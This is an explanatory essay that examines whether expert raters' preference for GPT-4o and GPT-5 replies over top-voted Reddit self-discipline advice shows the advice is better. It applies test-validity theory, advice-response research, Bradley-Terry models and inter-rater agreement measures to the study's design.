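# Does experts' preference for AI advice over top-voted forum answers show that the advice is better?

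## The finding and what is inferred from it

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Millions of people ask them for advice on everyday problems, such as how to keep to a routine, how to get out of a rut, or what to do about a job. Before chatbots, people took many of these questions to online forums, and many still do. On Reddit, a site of topic-based communities called subreddits, a person posts a problem, others reply, and readers vote each reply up or down. A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the top-voted answer is the reply with the highest score in the thread. It is harder for a chatbot to beat than a random reply because readers have already picked it out.

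Several research groups have asked people to choose between LLM replies and top-voted forum answers without telling them who wrote which. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) found that people who give advice for a living preferred the LLM replies. These raters read some short texts, scored them and ranked them. The inference that LLMs now give better advice than the best of Reddit may be true, but it goes well beyond those judgments.

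### Fifty posts, four replies each

Kumar and colleagues took their material from r/getdisciplined, a subreddit with more than two million subscribers where people ask for help with self-discipline. They collected the 1,000 top posts tagged "Need Advice" from April 2022 to April 2024. They kept two human comments from each thread: the top-voted answer and the comment at the 90th percentile, which outscored about nine in ten of the others. Three researchers removed posts about crises or self-harm and threads without usable comments. The team then drew 50 of the remaining 300 posts at random.

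For each of the 50 posts, the researchers generated one reply with OpenAI's GPT-4o and one with its GPT-5, which was the state of the art in August 2025. They included the older GPT-4o because many users were attached to its tone and had publicly asked OpenAI to bring it back. They instructed both models to write like a typical Reddit commenter, be conversational and succinct, respond to the details of the post, and avoid bullet points.

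In one of the posts, a 31-year-old with no job and no real friends, though in decent physical shape, asks how to fix his life. The top-voted answer is a single sentence advising him to learn to be a fitness instructor if he is good at training and likes helping people. GPT-4o's reply opens with praise for reaching out, lists five steps under bold headings (small goals, new interests, a routine, old friends, perhaps a therapist) and closes with encouragement. Personal training appears as one possibility under the second heading. GPT-4o had been instructed not to use bullet points, but the steps are numbered. Across the 25 posts for which Kumar and colleagues report word counts, the top-voted answers averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191.

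The 161 raters came from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and earned $8 an hour for a session of about 21 minutes. To qualify, they had to report working as a teacher, in human resources, as a career or professional-development coach, or as a therapist, well-being counsellor, nutritionist or personal trainer. Kumar and colleagues call the raters "experts" throughout but concede that they may not technically be experts. They all have practice in advising others, but they may not know what gets a stranger to keep a habit.

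Each rater judged two posts. After reading a post, the rater saw the four replies one at a time, unlabelled and in random order, and marked agreement from 1 to 7 with six statements about each. The first five were that the reply was likely to be effective, was clear and thorough, was supportive and respectful, fitted the person's situation, and seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance. The sixth was that the rater would go back to this commenter with another problem. The rater then ranked all four replies twice, without ties, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-run benefit, imagining that the person followed each reply consistently over the next few months.

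A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two texts, made directly or derived from a ranking. For example, a rater who ranks GPT-5 first and the top-voted answer third has preferred GPT-5 to the top-voted answer. A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise preferences. A source's win rate is the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins. The two models had similar win rates on overall effectiveness, clearly above those of both human comments. The gap between models and humans was wider on long-term benefit. The separate ratings also favored the models, with GPT-4o slightly ahead of GPT-5 on almost every statement. GPT-4o also scored above the top-voted answers on the statement about pleasing the person.

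The statistical support for this is weaker than the summary suggests. Kumar and colleagues show the win rates in a chart without giving the figures. Their abstract calls the models' lead significant, but the tests they report for the rankings compare the two models only with each other, and they report no test of the widening gap. The main result is probably real, since the lead is obvious on a chart with error bars, but the claim about long-term benefit deserves more caution.

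GPT-4o may have done better because some of the posts were in its training data, so the researchers repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, well after that data ends. GPT-4o again scored higher, averaging 5.98 out of 7 for likely effectiveness against 4.73 for the top-voted answers. The raters this time were three of the co-authors, who presumably knew the first round's results. The repeat makes the training-data explanation less likely but does little to address concerns about the raters.

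Kumar and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They measured perceived quality and did not follow anyone to see whether behaviour or well-being changed. They found no validated scale for everyday advice on discipline, so they assembled the six statements themselves from related research. They treat their comparisons as exploratory and leave the p-values unadjusted, although with many comparisons some will look significant by chance. The posts come from a single community whose members already know they want to change. Yet they write in their discussion that people now have technology that can "reliably provide higher-quality advice than the status quo", a claim that takes several steps to infer from the rankings.

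### Earlier contests with the top-voted answer

Five years earlier, the same kind of comparison had favoured the human answers. For *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) took 200 popular posts from late October and early November 2020, from subreddits on relationships, law, tech support and general life. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to choose the more helpful of the top-voted answer and a model's answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The best model, T5, had trained on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice and won 14.5 per cent of its comparisons. GPT-3, without that training, won 4 per cent, the same as a program that found the most similar old post and copied its top-voted answer. The second-highest-scoring human comment won 41 per cent, so the workers agreed with Reddit's voters only somewhat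 more often than not.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reported that a model's answers beat top-voted ones, though on explanations rather than personal advice. The model was a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a subreddit for simple explanations. Raters preferred its answers to the top-voted ones 69 per cent of the time, and to answers that people had written with the same search tool 56 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues trusted the Reddit comparison less. Even with the citations removed, the model's style differed from Reddit's, which made the comparison less blind. Without references, raters also had trouble checking facts. And many questions on the subreddit get only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted one may have had little competition.

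More polished writing alone can hardly explain the swing between 2020 and 2025. The models that Zellers and colleagues tested mixed up the people in a story, contradicted themselves and sometimes gave advice that the workers marked as dangerous. A pleasant tone would not have hidden those faults. Newer models have therefore improved in substance over earlier ones, but this doesn't show how much of their present lead over the top-voted answer comes from better advice.

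### What a score can mean

People who design exams and psychological tests distinguish a score from the construct, which is the attribute the score is supposed to measure. For an arithmetic exam the construct is skill at arithmetic, and for the rankings on r/getdisciplined it is the quality of advice.

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different raters, posts or occasions. A second panel of 161 putting the four sources in the same order would be a sign of reliability. In Nakano and colleagues' main comparisons, which used long and detailed instructions, two raters judging the same pair agreed 73 per cent of the time.

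Validity is how far evidence supports the meaning people give to a score. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes a similar definition from the joint standards of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, and describes it as a consensus after a century of disagreement. A panel that always chose the longer text would be perfectly reliable, but its choices would be poor evidence of good advice. Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, never to the test itself, and that this applies to ratings and judgements as much as to exam marks. The same ranking can therefore be good evidence that people in advising jobs like a reply but weak evidence that the reply helps.

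Messick names two ways a measurement can go wrong. The first, construct-irrelevant variance, is variation in scores caused by something other than what is being measured. His example is a test of subject knowledge whose wording is so difficult that poor readers score badly even when they know the subject. Similarly, sound advice might lose marks for its typos. The second, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a measurement leaves out part of what it should cover. For instance, Kumar and colleagues say they did not directly assess whether the advice was safe.

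Messick points out that people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics shouldn't affect scores on a test of mathematical knowledge alone, but it should count if the test is also meant to measure communication. The problem is worse for advice. A kind tone might sway the rater without making the advice better, or it might be what gets a discouraged person to try the suggestion. Nobody can say how much of the models' lead comes from irrelevant qualities without first defining good advice.

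In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish the broad concept people have in mind from a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition that a measuring instrument can follow. They observe that people in machine learning tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Kumar and colleagues partly supplied a definition with their six statements, each of which they justified from earlier research. But their headline result rests on the rankings, for which each rater decided what "most effective overall" meant.

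### From "preferred" to "better" in four premises

Written out in full, the inference from the rankings to better advice looks like this:

1. The choices record a judgement that raters share.
2. That judgement responds to the merit of the advice and not to its surface.
3. The comparison was fair.
4. Advice that people judge to be better does more good.

Conclusion: the LLMs' advice is better than the top-voted answers.

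This way of laying out a score's meaning follows Kane (1990), *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. Kane treats any interpretation of a score as an argument that runs from the score to a conclusion through a series of inferences and assumptions. Validating the interpretation means finding out whether that argument is plausible. He proposed this approach because test developers had plenty of guidance on how to run each kind of validity study but very little on which kinds to run, so they tended to collect whatever evidence was easiest to get. Kane recommends that they focus instead on the assumptions that look most doubtful from the start.

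Premise 1 can fail even when the average result is clear. A win rate well above half could come from raters who all mildly prefer the models' advice, or from a large group that loves numbered plans and a smaller group that hates them. In the second case, the average depends on who happened to sign up, and a different mix of raters might reverse it. About six people judged each post, and each of the 161 raters judged only two posts, too few to show much about their personal standards.

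The fitness-instructor example shows why premise 2 is hard to settle by looking at the replies. GPT-4o's answer is longer, warmer and tidier than the Reddit comment. It also contains more suggestions, including a therapist, which may be what this man needs. A rater who preferred it could have been responding to any of these. Raters also put GPT-4o, a model with a following for its tone, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that progress on general benchmarks does not carry over to advice, but one would equally expect it if tone strongly influenced the ratings. They ask whether the advantage is mainly stylistic, and ran a second study partly for that reason.

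The fairness in premise 3 concerns both what the models were compared with and the conditions of the comparison. Whoever wrote the top-voted answer was unpaid and writing in a public thread, for readers who could see the other comments. The models were told to write one helpful, self-contained reply, and the raters were also shown single replies. The blinding was imperfect too, since raters who were later asked to pick out the AI-written replies flagged the models' replies far more often than the human ones. Being preferred to one comment also doesn't show that a model's reply is better than the whole thread, which is what someone asking on Reddit gets.

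The second ranking, on long-term benefit, does not establish premise 4, because it collects forecasts. The raters never met the people who had asked for help and never learned what became of them. They were told to consider motivation, but they also had to imagine each reply being followed consistently for months, and people come to r/getdisciplined because they cannot do that. Their forecasts may still be good, but a ranking cannot show whether readers can predict which advice will work.

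The argument needs every premise to hold. If a reader gave each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the whole argument would have only about a 40% chance of holding. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which applies Kane's approach to AI evaluation, quotes his later warning that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. For example, adding a thousand raters would greatly strengthen premise 1 without strengthening premise 4. If any premise fails, the rankings cannot settle whether the models' answers are better than the Reddit answers, and the case needs other evidence. The models' answers could still be better.

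*When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that evidence about AI usually comes from separate studies by different people and is combined into one argument only later, so two findings can each be sound and still not support a conclusion together. The problem applies here because no single experiment has tested all four premises on the same replies. The evidence on rater agreement, style and the effects of advice comes largely from other texts, other raters and other kinds of advice, and each piece applies to r/getdisciplined only to the extent that those differences do not matter.

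## What makes advice good

Someone who calls one reply better than another could mean any of four things:

- Readers like it more.
- It comes closer to a professional standard.
- It recommends the right thing, given the facts.
- It leaves the recipient better off.

Often, though not always, the same reply wins on all four.

### How the four come apart

A man asks whether to lend his savings to a brother who has gambled away two earlier loans. "No, you won't see it again" is probably the right answer, but many readers would prefer a gentler reply, even if it left the question open. Raters for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of whether comfort displaces the answer in LLM advice, made this mistake while practising. The paper's guide to their errors includes marking down direct answers for harshness and mistaking length for substance. Under the guide, 600 words of reassurance can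 score 0, and 100 direct, usable words can score 3.

A kind reply can also leave out what the person most needs. Suppose someone has just read her card number to a fake bank employee and feels stupid. She will welcome a reply that tells her clever people fall for this every day, but it is poor advice if it doesn't also tell her to block the card. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests LLM advice on privacy, safety and security, scores replies against a written rubric instead of asking people which one they like. Its criteria for replies to scam victims include steps to prevent further loss.

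Professional standards can also conflict. Many professionals would call "see a lawyer" the responsible answer to a legal question. But except in emergencies, the guide in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* gives only a 1 to a reply that mainly sends the person to a lawyer, doctor or therapist, because the person wanted information now.

Sound advice can also fail because nobody follows it. Getting up at five to run every day might do a lot of good for a man who has never kept a routine, but telling him to do it will probably achieve nothing. People discount advice even when following it only means changing a number, which is much easier than changing a habit. In the usual experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises their own. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets of this kind.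 People moved 37 per cent of the way towards the advice when they knew nothing special about the adviser, and only 48 per cent when the description suggested a good one.

The right recommendation can also lead to a bad result through bad luck. A person can leave a failing firm on good advice and join one that closes a month later.

### One suggestion against five

The two replies to the 31-year-old, the one-line suggestion that he become a fitness instructor and GPT-4o's five steps, rate differently under each meaning of good advice. Besides lacking a job and friends, he writes that his parents are old and that he fears having no support once they are gone. He has some savings, and fitness is one of his few good habits. He wishes he felt he was making a difference in people's lives. He is sometimes miserable and doesn't interact well with others.

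More raters would almost certainly prefer GPT-4o's reply. It is friendly, mentions his fitness and savings, and looks as if it took some effort, while the top-voted answer could seem like an offhand remark.

GPT-4o probably also wins by the standards of a counsellor or coach. A trained person would want to respond to the man's misery, and GPT-4o suggests a therapist while the Reddit commenter ignores the subject. But a good counsellor would ask him questions before giving advice, and neither reply does. GPT-4o's list would do worse by other standards. *HelpBench* faults a set of actions that is too complex or time-consuming for the question, even if each action is useful, and a man with few habits might struggle with five new projects.

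The Reddit answer makes a better recommendation than it first appears to. The commenter picked out two of the most useful facts in the post, that the poster trains and that he wants to matter to other people, and suggested a job that uses both, personal training. The job would also bring him income and company. GPT-4o mentions personal training too, as a possible career and a way to meet people, but it does so in the middle of a list and doesn't connect it to his wish to help.

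On the other hand, being in decent shape doesn't qualify anyone to coach, and a job encouraging strangers may suit him badly if people really are fed up with him. The answer depends on facts he didn't give, such as what work he has done before, how long his savings will last and whether he is depressed. GPT-4o offered five steps, so at least one probably suits him whatever those facts are, but he can't tell from the reply which to try first.

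Nobody knows which reply would have left him better off. The single line might have led him to ask about work at his gym, or he might have taken it as a brush-off. The list might have got him to ring an old friend, or he might have skimmed and forgotten it. A rater has to weigh these possibilities, and two raters could agree about every detail and still rank the replies differently.

### What recipients respond to

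Communication researchers have studied which features of advice matter to the people who get it. According to *Understanding advice in supportive interactions*, earlier work concentrated on facework, the politeness that protects another person's self-image, and did not look systematically at what the advice recommended. Advice response theory covers both. It divides the content of advice into four parts, all as the recipient sees them:

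- efficacy: the action would solve the problem
- feasibility: the recipient could do it
- absence of limitations: it has no serious drawbacks
- confirmation: the recipient was already planning to do it

In this theory, politeness means making people feel liked, treating them as competent and leaving them free to decide. The theory also covers the adviser's expertise, trustworthiness, likeability and similarity to the recipient.

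MacGeorge, Guntzviller and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Advice Response Theory in Interactions With Friends*, tested the theory on real problems. Pairs of friends came to a laboratory and listed their current problems. The researchers picked the most serious one that the two had not yet discussed, and the friends talked about it for up to 15 minutes, with no instruction to give advice. Immediately afterwards, the 244 people who had received advice rated its quality, how much it helped them cope and whether they meant to follow it.

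Content predicted whether people meant to follow the advice. A rise of one standard deviation in content went with a rise of .75 standard deviations in intention. But content did not significantly predict how good people said the advice was (coefficient .11). Politeness did predict rated quality (coefficient .71), but it had no significant link to intention. If the raters of Reddit replies judge in the same way, a question about overall quality may mostly measure their reaction to a reply's politeness.

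The real division is probably less sharp. The quality score combined ratings of helpfulness, supportiveness and effectiveness, which favored politeness. Content and politeness were also closely correlated (.73), which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. In the raw correlations, people who thought the advice would work did rate it higher (.42). Vu, Li and High (2025) combined the existing studies in *Advice Response Theory* and found a milder version of the pattern. Content mattered more for intention than for judged quality, and politeness mattered more for judged quality and coping.

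Advice also isn't right just because someone intends to follow it. Participants in the laboratory study were more willing to follow advice that confirmed what they had already planned (.30), though they rated it hardly any better (.09). For example, someone who has already decided to quit their job with no savings will easily accept advice to quit.

In another theory, Feng's integrated model of advice giving, the helper should offer emotional support, then ask about the problem and help to analyse it, and only then make a recommendation. Feng (2014) tested this in *When Should Advice Be Given?* with 1,112 students in the United States and China. Each student read one version of a conversation with a friend, about either a failed exam or a badly paid part-time job. The advice for each problem stayed the same, but the support and the questions came before it, after it or not at all.

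On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the advice 5.74 for quality when the friend gave emotional support first and 5.15 without it. Their intention to follow the advice was 5.31 with support and 4.81 without. Questions about the problem had similar effects. These effects are small, with support explaining about 5 per cent of the variation in quality ratings and 3 per cent in intention, and the students were imagining the problem and the friend.

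GPT-4o's reply to the 31-year-old follows much the same order, with support before advice. Its closing encouragement matches a fourth step that *Advice Padded With Encouragement* adds to Feng's model. The Reddit answer contains only advice. Going by Feng's results, readers would rate GPT-4o's reply higher even if both had recommended the same thing. Some of the reply's warmth came from its instructions, since Kumar and colleagues told both models to act as an empathetic mentor and be encouraging.

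Some of the extra length may be useful explanation, though. In *The Effects of Argument Explicitness on Responses to Advice in Supportive Interactions*, 248 students read advice from a hypothetical friend. They rated it higher, and were more inclined to follow it, when the friend was polite and explained why the action would work, how they could manage it and what its drawbacks were.

### Whether warmth and clarity count

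Feng's students gave the same advice higher marks when it came with warmth, meaning a friendly and caring tone, and they said they would be more likely to follow it. The higher marks look like bias, but whether the students were wrong depends on whether warmth is part of the quality of advice.

The argument for counting how advice is delivered is that advice works only if people understand it, accept it and act on it, and a tone that makes them defensive can prevent that. Kumar and colleagues defend several of their statements this way: respect makes people less resistant, clarity helps them plan, and people are more likely to stick with advice that fits them. Comfort can also be a benefit in itself, as when a lonely man feels less alone for an evening, even if he never looks for a job. MacGeorge and colleagues found that politeness predicted how well people felt able to cope (.51).

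The argument against counting tone as part of what makes advice good is that tone doesn't show whether the recommendation is right. A warm reply can make a bad plan more attractive, and an LLM can write equally kindly about any plan. There is a somewhat stronger case for counting clarity, because readers can check a clear plan more easily than a vague one, though a clear plan can still be wrong.

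Both sides have a point, because warmth mostly makes a recommendation more influential, whether the recommendation is good or bad. A sensible test is to count a feature as quality to the extent that it improves what the recipient understands, does or gains. Numbered steps pass if they help people remember the advice or start sooner, but not if they only make the reply look thorough. Similarly, GPT-4o's opening praise has to keep the man reading or lift his mood; pleasing a rater who already has a job and friends isn't enough. Warmth that gets someone to follow bad advice counts against the reply.

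Some of the higher ratings in Feng's results do not seem to reflect a greater willingness to follow the advice. American students rated advice that came with emotional support higher than Chinese students did (5.81 against 5.41), but the two groups did not differ significantly in their intention to follow it. Feng suggests that Americans pay more attention to explicit efforts to comfort them. But the American students rated every version higher by a similar margin, so they may just have been more generous raters.

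However, nobody can apply the test just by reading the replies. It needs evidence about the people who receive them, because the same opening might help one person and irritate another.

### What the six statements cover

The statements that Kumar and colleagues showed their raters touch on all four meanings, though some only indirectly.

| Statement about the reply | Nearest meaning of "better" | What agreement leaves open |
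|---|---|---|
| Likely to be effective | Leaves the recipient better off | Whether the rater's forecast is correct |
| Clear and thorough | Meets a professional standard | Whether the plan is right |
| Supportive and respectful | Readers like it; meets a professional standard | Whether the tone does anything for the recipient |
| Fits the person's situation | Recommends the right thing | Whether the reply uses the person's details or only mentions them |
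| More concerned with pleasing than with objective guidance | Recommends the right thing (agreement is a bad sign) | Whether the pleasing reply is also mistaken |
| Would go back to this commenter | Readers like it | Whether the advice deserves that trust |

The statement about effectiveness measures perceived effectiveness, which is how well a reader expects the advice to work. Actual effectiveness is the advice's effect on the recipient's behaviour, decisions or well-being. The statement about clarity combines clarity with thoroughness, and an answer can have one without the other. The fitness-instructor answer is perfectly clear but not at all thorough, so a rater has to decide which quality to rate.

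Most of the researchers' reasons for choosing these statements concern whether people will accept the advice and act on it. None of the six statements directly covers whether the recommendation is correct or what could go wrong if the person followed it. The scoring instructions in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) come closer. They include a warning that the best response is not always the warmest, and separate questions about whether following the advice could leave the person worse off and whether the reply is longer than necessary.

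The missing questions are an example of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. The other threat he describes, construct-irrelevant variance, can raise or lower scores. The Reddit commenter wrote without capitals and shortened "people" to "ppl", which may have lowered the score of a good idea through irrelevant difficulty. GPT-4o's bold headings may have raised its score through irrelevant easiness. Messick warns that underrepresentation and irrelevant variance are both present in every assessment, so the same rater could reward the headings and overlook a missing warning.

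He also recommends studying how people arrive at their answers, for instance by asking them to think aloud. Kumar and colleagues did ask each rater to name one thing they would add to or change in each reply. Those comments show what raters found lacking, but they can't fully explain why raters preferred one reply to another.

### Whether merit causes the scores

For Messick and Kane, validity depends on the evidence and argument behind an interpretation. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

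A correlation between raters' rankings and the quality of advice is not enough to show that the advice they prefer is better. Suppose that the Reddit users who know most also write most neatly, and that raters reward only neatness. Their rankings would identify good human advice fairly well, but would stop being a good guide once the comparison included a program that writes everything neatly.

The requirement that the attribute exists is also a problem. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), which applies this definition to AI, gives the example of working memory. Researchers were unsure whether it existed separately from short-term memory. "Quality of advice" may likewise be a convenient label for several things rather than one attribute. If so, no ranking can measure it, though a ranking could still measure something narrower, such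 as how feasible a plan is.

The definition is easy to meet in one respect, because merit has to affect the scores but other things may affect them too. A ranking could therefore qualify even if it depended mostly on tone. Merit clearly has some effect. In 2020, the workers in *TuringAdvice* usually rejected models' advice when it mixed up the people in a story or suggested something dangerous.

Raters may not notice smaller faults. They would surely object if GPT-4o told the 31-year-old to spend his savings on lottery tickets, but they might not if it told him, kindly and in five numbered steps, to settle into a routine before looking for work, even though he needed a job first.

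## How rankings become a score, and whether raters agree

The 161 raters in the r/getdisciplined study each ranked the replies to two posts, giving 322 rankings. The argument's first premise is that these rankings reflect a judgement the raters share.

### What a win rate depends on

Kumar and colleagues turned each ranking into scores. A reply's score is the fraction of the other three replies ranked below it, so first place scores 1, second 2/3, third 1/3 and last 0. A source's average score is its win rate, which the researchers call its "probability of superiority".

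This figure depends on the competition as well as on the replies. Each model's reply faced two human comments and one reply from the other model. Suppose that a model's reply beats a human comment with probability p. When the two models' replies meet, one wins and the other loses, so the models average 0.5 in those contests. Over all three contests, the models' average score is

(2p + 0.5) / 3

The models would have averaged only 0.83 even if every rater had put both of them above both humans. An average of 0.65 implies that p, the chance that a model's reply beats a human comment, is about 0.73, which is a wider lead than the average may suggest.

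A reply's score depends on which other replies it is ranked against. If the researchers had replaced the 90th-percentile comment with a reply from a third, equally good model, the models' average would have fallen from 0.65 to about 0.58, even if raters thought no less of them. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-4o's ratings in their first study may look generous beside those in their second, because it had weaker competition in the first. In the second, raters judged four strong, edited replies.

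p is also an average over two human opponents, the top-voted answer and the 90th-percentile comment. Raters preferred the top-voted answer, so the models probably beat it less often than p suggests. The claim about the best of Reddit depends on how often the models beat the top-voted answer, and Kumar and colleagues don't report that result separately.

Their repeat with 20 newer posts allows a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o beat the top-voted answer. Three co-authors ranked GPT-4o's reply and two human comments, giving 3 points to the best and 1 to the worst. GPT-4o averaged 2.72, the top-voted answer 1.88 and the 90th-percentile comment 1.40. Each score is one more than the number of rivals beaten, so GPT-4o beat an average of 1.72 of the two human comments. Even if it always beat the 90th-percentile comment, it must have beaten the top-voted answer at least 72 per cent of the time.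 That is a clear lead, though the three raters were also running the study.

### One scale behind every choice

Statisticians can avoid the dependence on the pool by estimating a strength for each competitor. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to do this in 1927. He assumed that a person who considers an object forms an impression of it, and that the impression varies from one moment to the next around some average. The person chooses whichever object makes the stronger impression at the time. If the impressions of A and B vary independently, with the same normal spread σ around averages a and b, then

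P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula and a very similar curve:

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

How often A wins depends only on the gap between the two strengths. A wins 50 per cent of the time if the gap is 0, 73 per cent if A leads by 1, and 88 per cent if A leads by 2. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* groups the Bradley-Terry model with Elo, the chess rating system. A chess player's rating doesn't fall just because the next tournament is harder. Similarly, adding a third model would not in principle change the estimated gap between GPT-4o and the top-voted answer.

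In exchange, both models assume that a single dimension underlies all the choices. If GPT-4o beats the top-voted answer 73 per cent of the time, and the top-voted answer beats the 90th-percentile comment equally often, then GPT-4o has to beat the 90th-percentile comment 88 per cent of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. Imagine three replies to a post, a plan, a personal story and one blunt sentence, and three equal groups of raters who rank them as follows:

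- plan, story, sentence
- story, sentence, plan
- sentence, plan, story

The plan beats the story, the story beats the sentence, and the sentence beats the plan, each two times in three. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three replies the same strength and wrongly predict an even split in every contest. Each rater's ranking is coherent, but the model is wrong because it treats three different tastes as one.

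The question raters are asked can also change the scale. In Kumar and colleagues' second study, human comments edited by an LLM came first for overall effectiveness, but edited GPT-4o replies came first for long-term benefit. A single strength for each source can't account for both results. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* takes a more flexible approach to judgements of racism in texts, sorting annotators into groups with similar perspectives and estimating a separate scale for each group. With advice, this method might separate people who want a plan from people who want some understanding first, but it would probably need each rater to judge more than two posts.

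The ban on ties adds some noise to the rankings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three causes of variation in ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the need to pick one option when several seem reasonable. A rater who thought GPT-4o's reply and the top-voted answer were equally good still had to rank one higher. If such raters choose at random, they pull the win rate towards 50%. If they choose the tidier reply, a trivial difference in style counts as a full win.

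### Seeing the replies side by side

People can reverse their preferences when they see options together rather than separately. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one ($27 against $19). Most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but they can tell that a torn cover is a defect without comparing it to anything.

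Judging replies side by side therefore gives more weight to features that are hard to assess alone but easy to compare, such as the number of suggestions in a reply to a Reddit post. A single suggestion to become a fitness instructor might seem enough until the reader sees a reply with five steps. It is hard to judge whether coaching suits a man who gets on badly with people, and seeing a second reply doesn't help much. The rankings probably make thoroughness look more important than it would seem to someone reading a single reply.

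Seeing the options side by side may improve people's judgment. The number of entries in a dictionary arguably matters more than the cover, so Hsee's buyers may have judged better when they saw both dictionaries. Similarly, seeing GPT-4o suggest a therapist may make a rater notice that the Reddit commenter ignored the man's misery.

The models also scored higher when raters judged the replies one at a time, so the side-by-side format can't have produced the whole lead. But each rater scored all four replies in succession and could compare each with the ones before, so only the first rating was a separate judgement in Hsee's sense. Because the order was random, about 40 raters should have started with each source. Kumar and colleagues released their data, so if the files record the order, anyone could check whether the models still lead among those first ratings.

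### Raters and posts are both samples

Kumar and colleagues' two tests of the rankings have 160 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of raters, so the rater was the unit of analysis. Their methods section, however, describes win rates per post, which would give 49 degrees of freedom. A test across raters indicates whether the result would hold with new raters, but not whether it would hold with new posts.

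Psychologists often make this omission, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) point out in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*. Researchers show participants a few pictures or texts that stand for a whole category, then analyse the data as if no other examples existed. Judd, Westfall and Kenny show that this can bias the results substantially. They recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between participants and between stimuli together.

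Adding raters can't make up for differences between one set of posts and another. Suppose the top-voted answers to a dozen of the 50 posts were jokes. A thousand new raters would confirm that GPT-4o gives better advice than those jokes, but another 50 posts might have only two joke answers. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants raises the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which depends on the stimuli and may be low.

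Fifty posts are probably enough for the main result. If the models' true win rate against human comments varied from post to post with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the choice of posts would add a standard error of about 3 points. A win rate of 73 per cent would still be far above 50 per cent. This uncertainty matters much more for small differences, such as the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 or the amount by which the gap is wider on long-term benefit.

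The analysis of the 1-to-7 ratings has the opposite weakness. Kumar and colleagues used a mixed model that lets the average rating differ between posts, but they describe no term for raters. Each rater scored eight replies, and some people give higher marks than others. The model also does not let GPT-4o's advantage vary between posts. Barr, Levy and colleagues argue in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) that results from mixed models generalise best when the analysis includes every such source of variation that the design allows.

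### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose that raters choose between GPT-4o's reply and the top-voted answer, and GPT-4o wins 75 per cent of the time. Very different panels could produce this result:

- A random panel, in which every rater picks GPT-4o with a probability of 75 per cent, whatever the post.
- A divided panel, in which three-quarters of the raters always pick GPT-4o and the rest never do.
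- A united panel, in which everyone agrees about every post and GPT-4o has the better reply to three-quarters of them.

Two members of the random panel agree when both pick GPT-4o (0.75 × 0.75) or both pick the human (0.25 × 0.25), which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. None of this agreement reflects the merits of particular replies. Two people drawn from the divided panel also agree 62.5 per cent of the time, while members of the united panel always agree.

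Each rater in the r/getdisciplined study judged two posts, which could help to distinguish a random panel from a divided one. In a divided panel, every rater would favour the same side on both posts, while in a random panel only 62.5 per cent would. The 161 pairs of judgements would reveal a good deal about the panel, even though two posts reveal little about any one rater. Kumar and colleagues don't report this comparison or any coefficient of agreement between raters.

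Several coefficients could have filled the gap. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The random and divided panels would both score about 0, and the united panel would score 1. The correction for chance can be large. In Nakano and colleagues' comparisons for *WebGPT*, two raters agreed 73 per cent of the time. That would be an alpha of about 0.46 if the choices split evenly between the two sides, but only about 0.28 if one side won three-quarters of them.

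The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits ratings on a scale. It is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the things rated:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + error)

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, distinguish absolute agreement from consistency. Absolute agreement, which the formula above measures, requires raters to give the same scores. Consistency, which is all that matters for a ranking, only requires them to put the replies in the same order, and leaves out the variance between raters. If one rater gives three replies 6, 5 and 3 and another gives them 5, 4 and 2, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not.

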